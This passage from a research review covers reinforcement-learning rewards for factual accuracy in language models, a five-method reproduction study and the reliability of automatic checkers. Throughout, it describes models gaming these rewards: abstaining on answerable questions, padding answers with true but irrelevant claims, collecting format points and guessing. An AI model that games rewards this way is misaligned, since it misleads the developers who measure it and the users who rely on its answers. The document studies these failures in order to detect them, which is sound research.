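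*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rising reward can hide this collapse. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0, and the model gets half of all questions right. Its average reward is −1 if it answers everything and 0 if it answers nothing. The average reward would rise steadily as the model abstained more, even if it also abstained on questions it had a 90% chance of getting right, where answering would earn 0.6 on average.

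The penalty for drifting from the starting model should keep the model answering, but it weakens when the model rarely answers. If the model answers with probability *p*, the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty are both multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). That factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01, so a model that has nearly stopped answering is slow to start again. The proof covers only simplified models, but in a live test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took less than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model later recovered, but that result comes from a single run.

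GRPO can also cancel the penalty a developer has chosen. If seven of eight attempts are abstentions, the remaining answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 to get a 90% threshold in effect gets a 50% threshold on such questions.

### Adding true but irrelevant claims

Developers can discourage short answers by rewarding detail, but this encourages padding. At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a reward based on

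$$\frac{S}{1+T},$$

where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims. The 1 avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also favours longer answers, since one true claim scores only 0.5. For the economy answer, with its wrong export figure, the scores are:

| Change to the answer | Supported claims | All claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 0.905 |
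| Keep ten true claims and delete the rest | 10 | 10 | 0.909 |
| Add ten irrelevant true claims | 29 | 30 | 0.935 |
| Correct the export figure | 20 | 20 | 0.952 |
| Add 21 irrelevant true claims | 40 | 41 | 0.952 |

Adding ten irrelevant claims raises the score without fixing the error, and adding 21 raises it as much as correcting the error would. Padding is also easier, because the model can define "exports" without any information about the country but needs the right export figure to correct the error.

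An early model in the Meta study did something similar when asked who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues got the same behaviour when they repeated the training. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, their model wrote that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93. A plain "I don't know" would have scored 0 because it contains no claims.

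*Think Through Uncertainty* deducts a fixed amount for each claim, which discourages doubtful claims but not irrelevant ones. With a deduction of 0.3 per claim, ten irrelevant true claims would still add 7 points.

### Passing a format check

Many rewards include points for format, because a program has to find where the model's reasoning ends and its answer begins. A model can earn those points without knowing any more facts. *KnowRL* gives 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one, plus 2 for a correct answer or 1 for an abstention. An abstention in the right format therefore earns more (2 points) than a correct answer in the wrong format (1 point). The Meta reward gives −1 to any answer in the wrong format, so a perfect answer without the required markers scores lower than a completely false one with them.

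Amatya and colleagues used the Meta reward to score long answers from several differently trained models. The model trained on that reward scored highest, but only because all the others failed the format check. Developers should therefore plot the format points separately from the rest of the reward, because otherwise a model that has learned to use the markers will appear to have learned facts.

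### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

To prevent short and irrelevant answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu w.$$

The second part rewards detail. The third contains *w*, which is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 questions, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more. To make VeriScore fast enough for reinforcement learning, they checked claims in parallel, which cut the time to score an answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

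The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's:

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
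| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision wrote the answers GPT-4o judged worst. The researchers found that it had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Neither precision nor the number of supported claims would have revealed this.

The paper's main result, a fall in the hallucination rate from 55.0% to 31.9% of claims (23.1 percentage points), comes from the model trained on precision and relevance, with the weight for detail set to zero. A large weight for detail is risky because the formula can then reward adding irrelevant claims more than correcting an error. With λ = 0.1, adding ten irrelevant claims to the economy answer raises the first two parts of the reward by 0.071, while correcting the export figure raises them by 0.052. With λ = 0.01, correcting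 the figure raises them more.

The relevance part is worth 0.1, so padding brings no net gain if it makes the judge prefer the other answer. The relevance part gives less protection when the model knows nothing about the subject, because an irrelevant answer then loses little relevance credit.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the improvement is partly real. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model invented a founder and a deadly riot. The trained model left these out, although it gave the hospital's address and founding year twice. VeriScore produced both the reward and the final scores, using a different language model for each, and the researchers did not have people check the answers.

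### Reproducing five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods of factuality training. The five were the Meta method (which they call FactGRPO), FLAME, *KnowRL*, *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) and the method in *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

FAITH samples six answers to each training question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and how consistently it responds. It adds a description of this estimate in words to the prompt, then trains the model with a reward for correctness plus a bonus or deduction based on the estimate. A final stage looks up documents to correct the answer.

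The researchers first tried to repeat each method's own experiment:

| Method | Published result | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, precision on biographies compared with standard training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, answers preferred to those from standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| *FactAlign*, combined precision and completeness | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| *KnowRL*, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
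| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH without document search, precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

FLAME's accuracy gain replicated at about half its original size, but Lin and colleagues' claim that it doesn't make answers less helpful did not replicate. *FactAlign*'s gain replicated only with the published model, not with a retrained one. The retraining left out the general preference data used in the original, and the original paper also reports a small loss without that data.

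*KnowRL*'s result replicated in full but is little evidence of greater accuracy. The published model declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy score still rose, from 2.0% (nine of 449) to 5.7% (two of 35), only because the measure leaves out refusals.

### The same test for all five

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and gave all the models the same four tests. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 from TruthfulQA. VeriScore checked 495 biographies and answers to 253 fact-seeking instructions from the Alpaca-Fact set.

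| Training | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA right | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| *FactAlign* | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| *KnowRL* | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 10.1% |

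Only two methods significantly beat the untrained model, and only when the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the count. FAITH then had higher precision on biographies, but its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. Its training answers were so short that the average biography shrank from 274 words to three. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a combined measure of precision and completeness that runs from 0 to 1. This gain was no longer significant when the researchers slightly raised the number of claims expected in a complete answer.

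FactGRPO's higher SimpleQA score came from guessing. It answered 398 more questions than the untrained model but got only 18 more right, so the share of questions it answered wrongly rose from 15.4% to 53.4%. FAITH never declined a SimpleQA question. This may be partly because the bonus in its published formula depends on the question and not on the answer, so a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer.

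The researchers also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. This shows that the reward favours padding, but not that training caused the padding. They counted about 1.4 such claims in the average biography before any training and 1.1 after FactGRPO. The Meta study gives better evidence that training increases padding, because its researchers changed the reward and saw the answers change.

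### How reliable the automatic scores are

The choice of evidence affected the scores more than any training method did. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, because the Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The switch also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

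The choice of judge also affects the results. When an open model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced GPT-4o as the judge of the TruthfulQA answers, up to a third of the labels changed, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest. Even repeating a test can change its result. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted the same list of claims both times from fewer than half of them.

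Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They judged whether the search results supported each claim and agreed with each other 78% of the time. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held for all claims, a measured precision of 35% would mean a true precision of about 57%. A reward based on these verdicts would also penalise many supported claims.

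The filter for irrelevant claims makes a similar mistake. Of the claims it kept, 99% were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so the answers contained less padding than the filtered scores suggest.

### Weighing the reproduction against other results

The reproduction is good evidence that published gains are hard to repeat, but weaker evidence that factual rewards don't work. It used one small model, trained each method once, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. FactGRPO's average reward barely moved in 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and a run that short can't refute the fall of 23.1 points.

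The shared test also left out important parts of other methods. FLAME's central idea is to train a model on its own answers, but many of its training answers came from Llama 2 70B. FAITH ran without its document search. Dong and colleagues also define FAITH's task as giving short answers, so biographies are arguably an unfair test. That objection doesn't explain why FAITH's score on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 17.0%.

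Some of the best evidence for factual rewards comes from researchers who used them only as baselines, because they had no reason to exaggerate the gains. In *Only Say What You Know*, a VeriScore reward raised the combined score of the same Llama model from 61.5 to 68.0. In *KARL*, the three-way reward cut that model's wrong answers by about four-fifths, though mostly by making it abstain. The yes-or-no reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also produced large gains, as did F-DPO, but the developers of each method reported those gains themselves.

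AI companies report that their newest models are much more accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the factuality of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as state of the art. Rising AA-Omniscience scores also show real progress. But released models differ from their predecessors in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain came from a factual reward. To measure that, a developer has to train the same model with and without the reward and rule out reward hacking.

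### Checks that expose reward hacking

A developer can catch most of these tricks by reporting a few other numbers next to the factuality score:

| Check | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count supported claims | Precision rises but the answers say little | FAITH's biographies had the highest precision and 0.4 supported claims each |
| Count right answers and abstentions | Accuracy on attempted questions rises but right answers fall | *KnowRL*'s published model went from nine right answers to two |
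| Remove irrelevant claims | The gain disappears | FactGRPO led the untrained model on Alpaca-Fact by 62.4% to 61.8%, then trailed by 47.1% to 49.1% |
| Compare whole answers | A judge prefers the starting model | Rewarding precision and detail cut the preference rate to 36.9% |

The checker used for the final test should also differ from the one used in training, as in Pham and colleagues' study. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes an easy way to test the checker itself, by adding a neutral sentence such as "The summary entails information in the document" to each summary. The sentence adds no facts, so a checker that scores the longer version higher is responding to wording.

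A reward model also needs a test on types of error it never saw in training, and the test should include natural errors, which are harder to detect than induced ones. Malik and colleagues found that scores on natural and induced errors correlated above 0.85, so a test with only induced errors can rank reward models fairly well while overstating how good they all are. Conversations that users have flagged, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses to measure hallucinations, are another source of natural errors.

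The answering model's errors also need to be broken down by type after training. Suppose a reward model catches 90% of wrong names but only 10% of wrong percentages, and an answering model starts with 100 errors of each kind. Training then cuts the wrong names to 40 but raises the wrong percentages to 130. The reward model catches 100 errors before training and 49 after, so errors appear to have roughly halved. In fact, total errors have fallen only from 200 to 170, and wrong percentages have risen by 30%.
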